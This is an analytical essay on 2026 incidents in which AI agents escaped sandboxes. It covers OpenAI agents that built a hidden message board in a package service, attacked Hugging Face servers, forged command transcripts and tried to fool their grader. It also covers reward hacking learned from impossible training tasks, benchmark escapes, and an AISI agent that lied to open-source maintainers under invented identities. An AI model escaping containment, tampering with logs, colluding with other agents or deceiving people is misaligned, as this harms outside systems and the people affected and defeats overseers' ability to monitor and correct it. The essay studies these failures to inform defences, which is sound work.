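Strong authentication requires proof of identity that is hard to guess or reuse. A random twelve-character password of letters and digits has 62^12, or about 3 × 10^21, possibilities. At a million guesses a second, an attacker would need about 50 million years on average, and an attacker a thousand times faster would still need about 50,000. Reasoning can't shorten the search if the password is random. Gemini's successful guess is therefore stronger evidence of a weak password than of Gemini's ability.

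Longer passwords would not have protected the other two companies, because their login details were in a public repository. A company needs two-factor authentication or short-lived credentials to guard against theft. CoSAI blames part of the damage at Hugging Face on a database password that never changed and a network key that the agents could reuse.

A stricter remedy is to keep real credentials out of the sandbox. Willison describes a system in which code in the sandbox is given a placeholder instead of a password. When the code sends a request to an approved site, a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real password. Willison also quotes Anthropic's point that credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak out of it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

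However, the proxy cannot distinguish harmful requests to an approved site from harmless ones. In the Australian gym case, a consumer agent built on Claude was using a gym's booking system on somebody's behalf and cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked to. According to CoSAI, the system checked which functions the agent could call but not whose booking it was changing. A sandbox would not have helped, because the agent stayed within the access it had. Least privilege still applies, but the gym would have had to enforce it for each booking.

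Operators also keep giving agents bigger jobs. Anthropic divides the risk of using an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. According to its *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 it granted such access routinely because its developers got more done that way. Such an agent may have only the access its job requires, yet it can do far more harm than its predecessor.

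### When something starts to search

The main reply to this view is that the defenses were weak, but weak defenses used to be good enough surprisingly often. A misconfiguration can stay harmless for years if nobody has written a script to exploit it and no human intruder happens to look there.

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 would uncover an obscure opening in a system. If passing attackers make 100 attempts a year, they have about a 1 percent chance of finding it in any year, and the system's owner may never learn that it exists. If agents make 100,000 attempts on the same system, the chance that every attempt misses it is 0.9999^100,000, or less than one in 20,000.

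Irregular's open connection fits this pattern. It was there by April, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about it until late July. A scripted test that contacted only its assigned target would never have revealed it. Even agents rarely exploited it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six, about one in 23,500, in which Claude broke into real systems or caused a break-in. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had roughly a 4 percent chance of finding even one case.

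CoSAI reports that in tests of nine leading models against a hardened sandbox, some models found a gap in one of the sandbox's filters without any prompting. The official documentation for that type of filter had warned about the mistake that caused it for a decade, but the sandbox's builders made it anyway. Both sides can cite this case, since following the documentation would have prevented the gap, but a less patient attacker might never have found it. Newer models in the same tests tried more of the standard attacks but missed this gap, so greater ability did not reliably lead to the discovery.

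The container specialists at iximiuz Labs draw a similar lesson from the OpenAI incident in *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*: "everything that can be exploited will be exploited". They find it unsurprising that flaws can be combined, but much more surprising that agents are already so good at combining them. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports a tester's conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine is no longer enough to contain the most capable agents.

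Green raises a problem that better isolation of each agent would not remove, because it would spread through channels that the agents need for their work. The messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another changed what the recipients did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green calls this "the two halves of a worm": a message that takes over an agent, and an agent that carries the message to the next. The same thing could happen in ordinary use if email or shared documents took the place of the package service and people's personal agents took the place of the test runs. Green notes that nobody has yet seen a self-replicating message of this kind in the wild.

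Defenders can also search for flaws, which weakens the reply somewhat. CoSAI recommends that operators automatically check before every agent run that the sandbox blocks the network and protects the files it should. Such a check would probably have caught Irregular's mistake on the first day. It would not have found the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service, although OpenAI could have set its own agents to look for such flaws.

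The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. McKerchar is largely right about which controls matter, since nobody has proposed a replacement for least privilege or segmentation. But people who call agents a new kind of adversary are also right that defenders have less room for error in applying those controls.

Each side accepts part of the other's argument. McKerchar accepts that the July incident proved AI can carry out an intrusion from start to finish, and that agents speed attacks up. He cites an attacker who used a dozen agents to test ways around security software and produced nearly 80 modules in days instead of weeks. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, his follow-up about the Anthropic incidents, he also allows that a model's own training and instructions add useful protection, though he wants fixed controls wherever possible. OpenAI warns of a new threat model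 but says in the same report that the old fundamentals remain vital.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" had driven it. In August, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI still thought its problem was mostly prosaic. Anthropic's July account judged its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, though it added that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. Better security engineering can block an agent's escape route without explaining why the agent looked for one while it had an assigned task.

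## The view that the problem begins with training and task design

An agent escapes a sandbox only if it tries to leave and the attempt works, so even a very capable agent will stay in a weak sandbox if it has no disposition to leave. Reasoning ability and weak engineering mostly affect whether an attempt works. Some researchers think it matters more why agents try at all, which they attribute to how companies train agents and what tasks they give them. The chance of escape is the chance that an agent tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt works, so making agents 100 times less likely to try prevents as many escapes as making each attempt 100 times less likely to succeed.

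Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the strongest version of this case. It calls defective training tasks, which an agent can cheat on or cannot solve without cheating, "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior". Anthropic does not think they are the only cause.

### How training can reward a break-in

Developers train agents partly with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the result, and training reinforces the agent's behavior in high-scoring runs. If the grader checks only the result, an agent can earn a good score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark for this behavior, gives the example of an agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug.

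Impossible tasks make the problem worse. Many training methods have a model attempt the same task several times and then reinforce what it did in the attempts that scored above average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an impossible task, and seven are honest and score 0 while one cheats and scores 1. The average is 1/8, so the cheating attempt is 7/8 above it and training strongly reinforces cheating. If the task were solvable and six of the seven honest attempts succeeded, the average would be 7/8. The cheating attempt would then be only 1/8 above average, and training would reinforce each of the six honest successes just as much.

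OpenAI found runs like this in the training behind its July incident. It had asked one agent to recreate a software library that the agent could test but not read. The agent exploited a flaw in the setup to reach the hidden library, copied it and received a positive reward. The agent that used its browser's administrator rights to change the time on a social media post also received a positive reward.

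OpenAI then reviewed the agents' written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the incident. It found that out-of-bounds probing of the surrounding infrastructure increased over the part of the run it examined. Agents were especially likely to probe when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. This fits the mechanism, but the model was presumably also becoming more capable and persistent, and either change could have increased probing. Separating these causes would require comparing models that had earned rewards for cheating with models that had not.

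Anthropic ran an experiment closer to that, training a model of its Opus class on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or reviewers had found that they could. In simulations based partly on the July incident, the trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of outside companies. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

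This is the best evidence that learning to cheat can lead to break-ins, because the model served as its own comparison. But a model could cheat in all 80 environments, whereas in the spring Anthropic had flagged a little over 10 percent of its normal training environments, for problems that included broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as opportunities to cheat. The experiment therefore can't show how much cheating in training contributed to any real incident. An earlier Anthropic study found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom partly reproduced that result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

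It is hard to predict what a model will learn from a reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing program that earned rewards for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. In their own study, they took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each one that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run were more likely to do what the grader would reward.

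The July agents also seemed preoccupied with their grader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so they could fool it. They tried hard to disguise their actions, which they believed the grader would read, but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. METR suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning.

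OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they came to leave messages wherever they could partly because they generalized from this training. The rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant during the training run OpenAI examined, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

The security failures also affected training. OpenAI trained the model behind most of the July activity while agents could use the package service as an unintended message board and a route to the internet. Agents could earn rewards for using those openings to finish otherwise impossible tasks. A working network block in May would have stopped that month's escapes and removed one of the ways that later agents learned to look for an escape.

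Anthropic's experience suggests that such defects are hard to eliminate. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, so it froze all changes for about a month. Even so, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

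### What the impossible tasks show

In July OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must attack a program through one specified flaw per task. Some of these flaws turned out to be impossible to exploit in the way the task required. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), but that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

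The correlation is very strong, but it doesn't by itself show that impossible tasks caused agents to look for a way out. An agent that solves its task can stop, so agents with unsolved tasks probably had more time to find the board. They also had more reason to post, because they still needed help. Either effect would strengthen the correlation.

The transcripts provide better evidence of cause. According to METR, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat through the package service had usually received an impossible task. Many thought of downloading another version of the target software or searching for instructions online. This led them to the package service, where they noticed traces of other agents. However, METR used AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and warns that these readers made mistakes.

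An unsolved task may still be possible. METR estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the targets are impossible to exploit as intended, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above 198. Both figures could be right if some agents got correct answers in ways the benchmark's designers had not intended. This is plausible because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

Having an impossible task was also not enough to bring an agent to the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if there were only 20,000, spread evenly across the benchmark, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198 unsolved tasks, but only about 1,200 agents in total joined the board. Once the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. METR attributes this partly to the agents' general inclination to help their peers, so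 the impossible tasks may explain how the board began better than why so many agents took part in the attack.

A separate case at AISI makes it less likely that the pattern was unique to OpenAI. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model whose cybersecurity task was impossible because of a misconfiguration. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

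Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable in principle. This is sensible and fairly easy for most kinds of work, but it is harder for tasks like ExploitGym's, because people may not know whether a flaw is exploitable until someone exploits it.

### Whether the disposition is fixed

In a July 2026 study of cybersecurity tests, AISI examined whether more capable models cheat more often, counting any shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules as cheating. They did not, although every model tested tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted. AISI concluded that training methods strongly shape the behavior. This matters because better training could do little about reward hacking if it came automatically with ability.

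The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates ranging from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. With 475 runs per model, the difference between those two is probably real, but the smaller differences among OpenAI's three models could easily be due to chance. The rates are minimums because AISI used an AI monitor that may have missed some cheating.

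Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company, which tests AI safety, launched it in December 2026 and found a much wider range. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The older *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks where they could skip a check or tamper with the scoring.

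| Test | Type of task | Lowest cheating rate | Highest cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Multi-step tool use | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (a DeepSeek-R1 model) |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary tasks | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

Gray Swan's results are hard to reconcile with a fixed disposition to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models, cheated least. Cheating rates varied widely among Google's models, from 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon to 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Training may not explain all of these differences, because Google's Flash models are built to be fast and cheap, and a weaker model can complete fewer tasks honestly.

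A single model's cheating rate also depends on the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early set of programming tasks. Its successor, Opus 4.7, cheated in 9.1 percent of AISI's runs. Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously tested, yet in AISI's tests Sol cheated slightly less often than GPT-5.4.

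A low rate on ordinary tasks may therefore be weak evidence about containment. In September, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, meaning software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. An updated version did best in Gray Swan's test two months later. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, but Gray Swan's test covered ordinary office and programming work and could have missed it.

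### What the production setup changes

The models that broke out in July ran without the harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that OpenAI's customers get. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. Preliminary experiments with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also showed a reduction that large.

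Such a large drop when the same models ran in another setup suggests that training had not given them a fixed drive to break out. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so we can't tell from its figures which change mattered more. Clear limits alone had not been enough in July, when agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

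*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested instructions separately, giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent of runs, about a fourfold drop. But cheating increased in four models, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure, which is worse for containment. OpenAI's 100-fold figure is probably closer to the best a good setup can do than to what an operator should expect from adding a few rules.

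Even a 100-fold drop in the share of agents that attack infrastructure can leave a problem at scale. If a fifth of 20,000 agents would attack under the test setup, 40 still would after the drop. In July, a single agent's discovery could help hundreds of others through the message board.

The production setup also protects customers more than it protects the laboratories. Developers remove safeguards when they want to measure everything a model can do, and agents in training often run without them too. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters before its own July incident, and it notes that the public does not get models without them. The sandbox therefore matters most in settings where the 100-fold reduction may not apply.

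Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. Its AI classifier labeled 237 of them as unauthorized access. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. Still, they make it unlikely that production setups have nearly eliminated the problem.

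### Why a sandbox cannot rely on a good disposition

Security engineers reply that a sandbox exists to contain badly behaved programs, which is why Lampson required confinement to work for any program. A sandbox that holds only well-behaved agents has failed at its main job. The companies that stress training seem to agree in practice. Anthropic dealt with containment and monitoring first after its incidents, and OpenAI designed its new research sandboxes assuming that an agent may compromise any one part of them.

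An agent that behaves well alone can also start cheating when it works with other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, and found that seeing a teammate's cheat often led an agent to cheat too. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, though they rarely did so when working alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Tests of agents working alone, like most of those above, could therefore seriously underestimate how often agents will misbehave in a group.

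Outsiders can also deliberately get an agent to break its rules. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to do this to models. In its November 2026 contest, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4 percent against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once against even the most resistant model (1 - 0.997^1,000). An agent that reads web pages, email or a shared message board may be exposed to many such attempts.

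Those who emphasize training can answer that a good disposition is still a useful extra barrier. But thousands of agents may be copies of the same model, so a message that persuades one to break out may well persuade the others. A disposition that holds in nearly every separate test can therefore still fail in hundreds of agents at once.

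## Whether agents find ways out that nobody listed

An operator can close a way out of a sandbox in advance only if somebody has thought of it. People who stress ordinary security engineering expect agents to escape mainly through known weaknesses, such as default passwords, unpatched software and open connections, which a careful operator can find and fix. If agents also find ways out that nobody has listed, fixing the known ones will not be enough, and that would be important support for the view that agents are a new kind of adversary. The question matters less to people who stress training, because an agent that isn't looking for a way out is unlikely to find one, known or not.

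Operators can easily mistake their own oversight for an agent's invention. An agent that gets out with a forgotten default password surprises its operator, but a decent checklist would have included that password. A route can be new in a stronger sense if the agent finds a new flaw (a zero-day), combines known flaws that looked harmless separately but are dangerous together, or finds a new use for a service it is allowed to use. In the last case, the service is working as designed, so there is no flaw to patch.

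### Tests built on known weaknesses

SandboxEscapeBench, a set of container tests that Marchand and colleagues first published in March 2026, deliberately uses only known weaknesses. Each of its 18 tasks contains a documented weakness with a working exploit. Four of the weaknesses are in software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the software and settings that run a single container, and six are in the kernel. The agent is told that it is in a container and must get out, but not which weakness is present. It succeeds if it retrieves a short piece of text stored outside the container.

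To keep escapes harmless, the researchers put each container inside a virtual machine and stored the text there. An agent that broke out of the container was still inside the virtual machine, which separated it from the computer running the test. A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional with experience of container escapes would need, and two other experts independently gave similar ratings. A task rated 1 or 2 should take such a person less than half an hour.

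Every model attempted each task five times. In the first results, large models usually solved level 1 and 2 tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 percent of their attempts at level 3 (95 percent confidence interval, 26 to 56 percent), and no model solved any task at level 4 or 5. Smaller models often matched the larger ones on the simplest misconfigurations but fell far behind on tasks that took several steps.

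Those scores were soon out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, solved every task at least once. It made five attempts at each of the 18 tasks and failed in 14 of the 90, each time after crashing its own sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because on a real system it would attract attention and end the agent's run. The newer models also had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the earlier ones, which may explain some of the improvement.

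Even a perfect record on known weaknesses is poor evidence that an agent can find unlisted ones. A model may have read about the known weaknesses in training, and an operator can close them all by patching software and correcting settings. The researchers tried to separate finding a weakness from using it by telling two models which weakness was present. With small budgets, both models escaped much sooner when given this hint, so without it they had probably spent much of their early effort finding the weakness. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. An agent that is good at exploiting a flaw it has been told about may therefore still be poor at finding unlisted flaws.

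The more relevant escapes used four routes that the researchers had not intended. At least two used default login details left in the virtual machine, and another used a known flaw in a kernel that the researchers had set up with a different flaw. None of these three would have surprised a security engineer. But the researchers missed them even though they had built sandbox software themselves and knew that agents would try to get out. They found the unintended routes by reading transcripts of successful escapes. The case suggests that experts' lists of escape routes are incomplete, but it is only weak evidence that agents invent new methods.

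### Earlier escapes by o1 and Mythos Preview

Agents had been finding overlooked routes since at least 2024. That year, during a capture-the-flag task, OpenAI's o1 model found a badly configured management service on the test computer and used it to read protected files. Marchand and colleagues cite the case as one reason for building their tests.

Mythos Preview went further in April 2026. This was an earlier version than the one Anthropic announced, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity* page. Its sandbox let it contact only a few online services, and it was told to get past that limit and message a researcher. According to Futurism, it developed a "moderately sophisticated" exploit that turned the limited connection into general internet access. The researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model did not reach its own weights (the numbers that make up a model)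 or any of Anthropic's internal services, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*.

The model had also used this technique to reach the internet during training, when nobody had asked it to. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found attempts to get around network restrictions in about one episode in 2,000, and successes in about one in 10,000. In every case Anthropic found, the model used the access only to complete its task, for instance by downloading data that gave it a shortcut. Training may have reinforced the first successes, so the later ones may not have been separate discoveries.

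### From a package service to Hugging Face

The events at OpenAI in the following months provide far more detail. The first known sign came on 20 April, when an agent wrote its own file to the internal package service. After the request for a protein file on 12 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message channel.

According to OpenAI, by 26 May agents were exploiting a flaw in the service to make it contact the internet for them, partly using information from the message board. On 26 June they used a second, previously unknown flaw to give the ordinary shared login administrator rights. They ran their own commands on the service for about a week, until it crashed on 4 July.

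OpenAI's repairs in effect tested how much an operator gains by closing known routes. On 5 and 6 July the security team removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the routes it had identified and restricted the requests agents could make. It also rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The first three attempts to reach the internet through the new version failed. METR's transcripts of the next large round of tests begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's timeline shows agents reaching an outside website about three hours later.

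By the following afternoon, agents had also found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt service. Late that evening, another agent, which took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task, used a different method to start a second message board, apparently without knowing about the first. The second board became the main one.

The speed of this recovery is better evidence of unlisted routes than any single exploit, because OpenAI had just closed the routes it had identified. But it should have identified more. The leaders of the July response did not know how agents had been using the message board, so they repaired a break-in without asking what else an agent could do through the service.

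On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and a second agent did the same independently. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, so the agent went through the package service instead. Another agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service to replace a trusted test program with one it controlled, in an attempt to make the machine it was supposed to attack load the replacement. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

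The agents then moved on to other companies' systems. They took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base, but did not breach Modal's own isolation. On 10 July an agent found 14 working logins for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. The next day agents exploited flaws in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded data, first to get some of the company's credentials and then to run commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers in all and copied four private code repositories.

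The attack had largely faded before Hugging Face shut it down. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked the rest out on 13 July. OpenAI's systems remained exposed for another week. When its responders cleaned the package service on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

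Some outside evidence supports the claim that these flaws were unknown. OpenAI reported the flaws in the package service to the company that makes the software, and worked with it to reproduce them and check the patches. At least one now has an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

### How the agents cooperated

According to METR and Redwood Research, the roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of those attackers ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

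Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. They could have submitted these answers for a perfect score. But they wrongly believed that the grader would check their methods, so they spent the next several days looking for ways to deceive it.

Some agents organized others. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that could be traced to it. It also assigned recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to run experiments that risked ruining their own tasks but would produce information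 for the other agents.

Agents duplicated work and got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause. After problems with impersonation, the agents developed a way to sign messages cryptographically.

Agents that share what they find are more likely to escape by an unlisted route, because only one of them has to make each discovery the route requires. Suppose an escape requires three discoveries, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one in a billion chance of making all three, so the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents escapes is about one in a million. If the agents share what they find, the chance that at least one of them makes a given discovery is 1 - 0.999^1,200, or about 70 percent. The chance that the group makes all three is then about 34 percent (0.7^3).

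Real agents are less independent than this, since copies of one model are likely to share many ideas and blind spots. But the July attack did depend on discoveries by different agents. One agent found working Hugging Face logins and the first flaw in its data processing. Another was the first to run commands on the company's servers, and hundreds of others joined in. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

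One of these was a way to tamper with the record of what an agent had done. Agents got out of their containers and replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so that a transcript could show one command while the agent ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined, though every instance it noticed was a small and obvious test. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Whether tampering affects those logs matters because defenders usually discover an unlisted route by reading the record, as Marchand and colleagues did.

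### Limits of the six-day inquiry

Much of this account depends on a short investigation. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI, although the initial plan was for two. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the data came from 7 July onwards. The scope excluded how the models learned this behavior, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and what agents later did to OpenAI's own systems.

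OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators reported no other redactions important to their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI, though it gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

The investigators worked from the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected with searches. Many transcripts were missing small parts, and the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. They could not run the research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly.

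Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, using about $400,000 worth of credits. That model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. METR also found that the model often adopted the agents' viewpoint uncritically, which may have made them seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The number of messages is therefore probably more reliable than the account of who organized whom.

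### A route through people

In late July, agents at AISI took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. The unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of those runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had isolated them from its own systems with virtual machines, which they did not try to break out of.

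The most serious case involved an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes and describes, the agent found an open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of its task, and proposed a change containing malicious code. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent invented other people to vouch for it and wrote to the maintainers under false names. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to back up the denial. A maintainer rejected the change, but a suspicious member of the public had opened the code in a secure environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment.

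Deceiving people into accepting bad code is an old method, and AISI had not blocked internet access or told the agents to avoid deception. Willison was not at all surprised that agents with an open connection and no safety filters attacked real targets, but AISI had not anticipated behavior this severe. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this behavior the clearest example it had seen of an agent persistently acting in a potentially deceptive way toward a real person without being specifically told to.

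The case also shows that a test can miss a route because its designers defined the problem too narrowly. SandboxEscapeBench does not cover agents persuading the people who run a test. A sandbox that withstood all 18 of the benchmark's tasks would still have let this agent write to the maintainers, because AISI had permitted the connection the agent used.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 rate probably doesn't predict well how often the model would act this way elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. An agent had also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. As at OpenAI, one agent's discovery made the next agent's task easier, this time through a public website.

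Errors in some task instructions led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. It is unclear how well the agents understood that the people were real. Anthropic left the incident out of its September assessment of similar cases and said it would examine the transcripts later. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation can still find an unlisted route, but its behavior is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a real person.

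AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. It acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse results, and that a more capable agent might have overcome that vigilance.

### Which kinds of novelty the cases show

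Sorting the cases by what the agents used shows that many surprising escapes involved no new method.

| Case | What the agent used | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| SandboxEscapeBench, planned routes | Documented weaknesses | None |
| SandboxEscapeBench, unplanned routes | Default logins and a known flaw, in at least three of the four | None, though the designers had missed them |
| o1, 2024 | A badly configured service | None, though the operator had missed it |
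| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A restricted internet connection | A new flaw or a new use of a permitted service |
| OpenAI's message board, May 2026 | The package service and a shared login | New use of a permitted service |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face break-ins, June and July 2026 | Unknown flaws and exposed logins | New flaws, combined with known weaknesses |
| OpenAI's research cluster, 19 July 2026 | A published flaw that OpenAI had not patched | None in the flaw itself |
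| AISI, July 2026 | Permitted internet access and a public code-hosting site | New use of a permitted service |

The evidence that agents can find new flaws is strong, since they found several in the package service and at Hugging Face. But a new flaw can belong to a familiar type, and the one that first gave OpenAI's agents internet access was of a type common enough to have a standard name. Removing the service's internet connection would have closed that route even if the defender didn't know about the flaw. OpenAI has since removed the service itself from its research sandboxes.

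There is less evidence that agents combine known flaws in new ways than OpenAI's warnings might lead readers to expect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined known weaknesses, such as exposed logins, with unknown flaws, so we can't tell how far they would have got with the known weaknesses alone. One agent used a stolen login and several public web tools, none of them apparently faulty, to retrieve data from Hugging Face. OpenAI rightly calls this creative, but the agent was combining ordinary tools rather than known flaws. On 19 July, other agents created a new administrator login from key material that earlier agents had left in storage, which is closer to what a human intruder would do.

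New uses of permitted services are probably the hardest escape routes to list, because defenders can search for flaws, but a useful service has many uses that its owner never considered. Agents running on models from two companies found such uses at OpenAI and AISI. A defender can still limit these uses without predicting each one. For example, an agent that can reach only approved download sites cannot email a maintainer unless one of those sites will send the message for it.

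In these cases, agents did find ways out that their operators had not listed, which supports the new-adversary view on that narrow question. The cases are weaker evidence that ordinary engineering has stopped working, because several of the new routes went through a service that had more access than its job required.

All of these cases are also judged in hindsight, and once people know about a route, they can easily insist that any competent reviewer would have listed it. In a better test, the operators would write down every route they could think of and seal the list before any agent started. Researchers could then count the escapes that were not on the list and sort them by kind. If they gave human testers and ordinary scanning software the same sandbox, they could also see which routes only agents had found.

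Such a test would have to be large. If agents find no unlisted route in n independent runs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n. Three hundred clean runs would rule out rates above about 1 percent. But Mythos Preview got around its network restrictions in only about one training episode in 10,000, and ruling out a rate that low would take about 30,000 clean runs. The runs would also have to include groups of agents that could communicate, since an agent tested alone cannot use what another has found.

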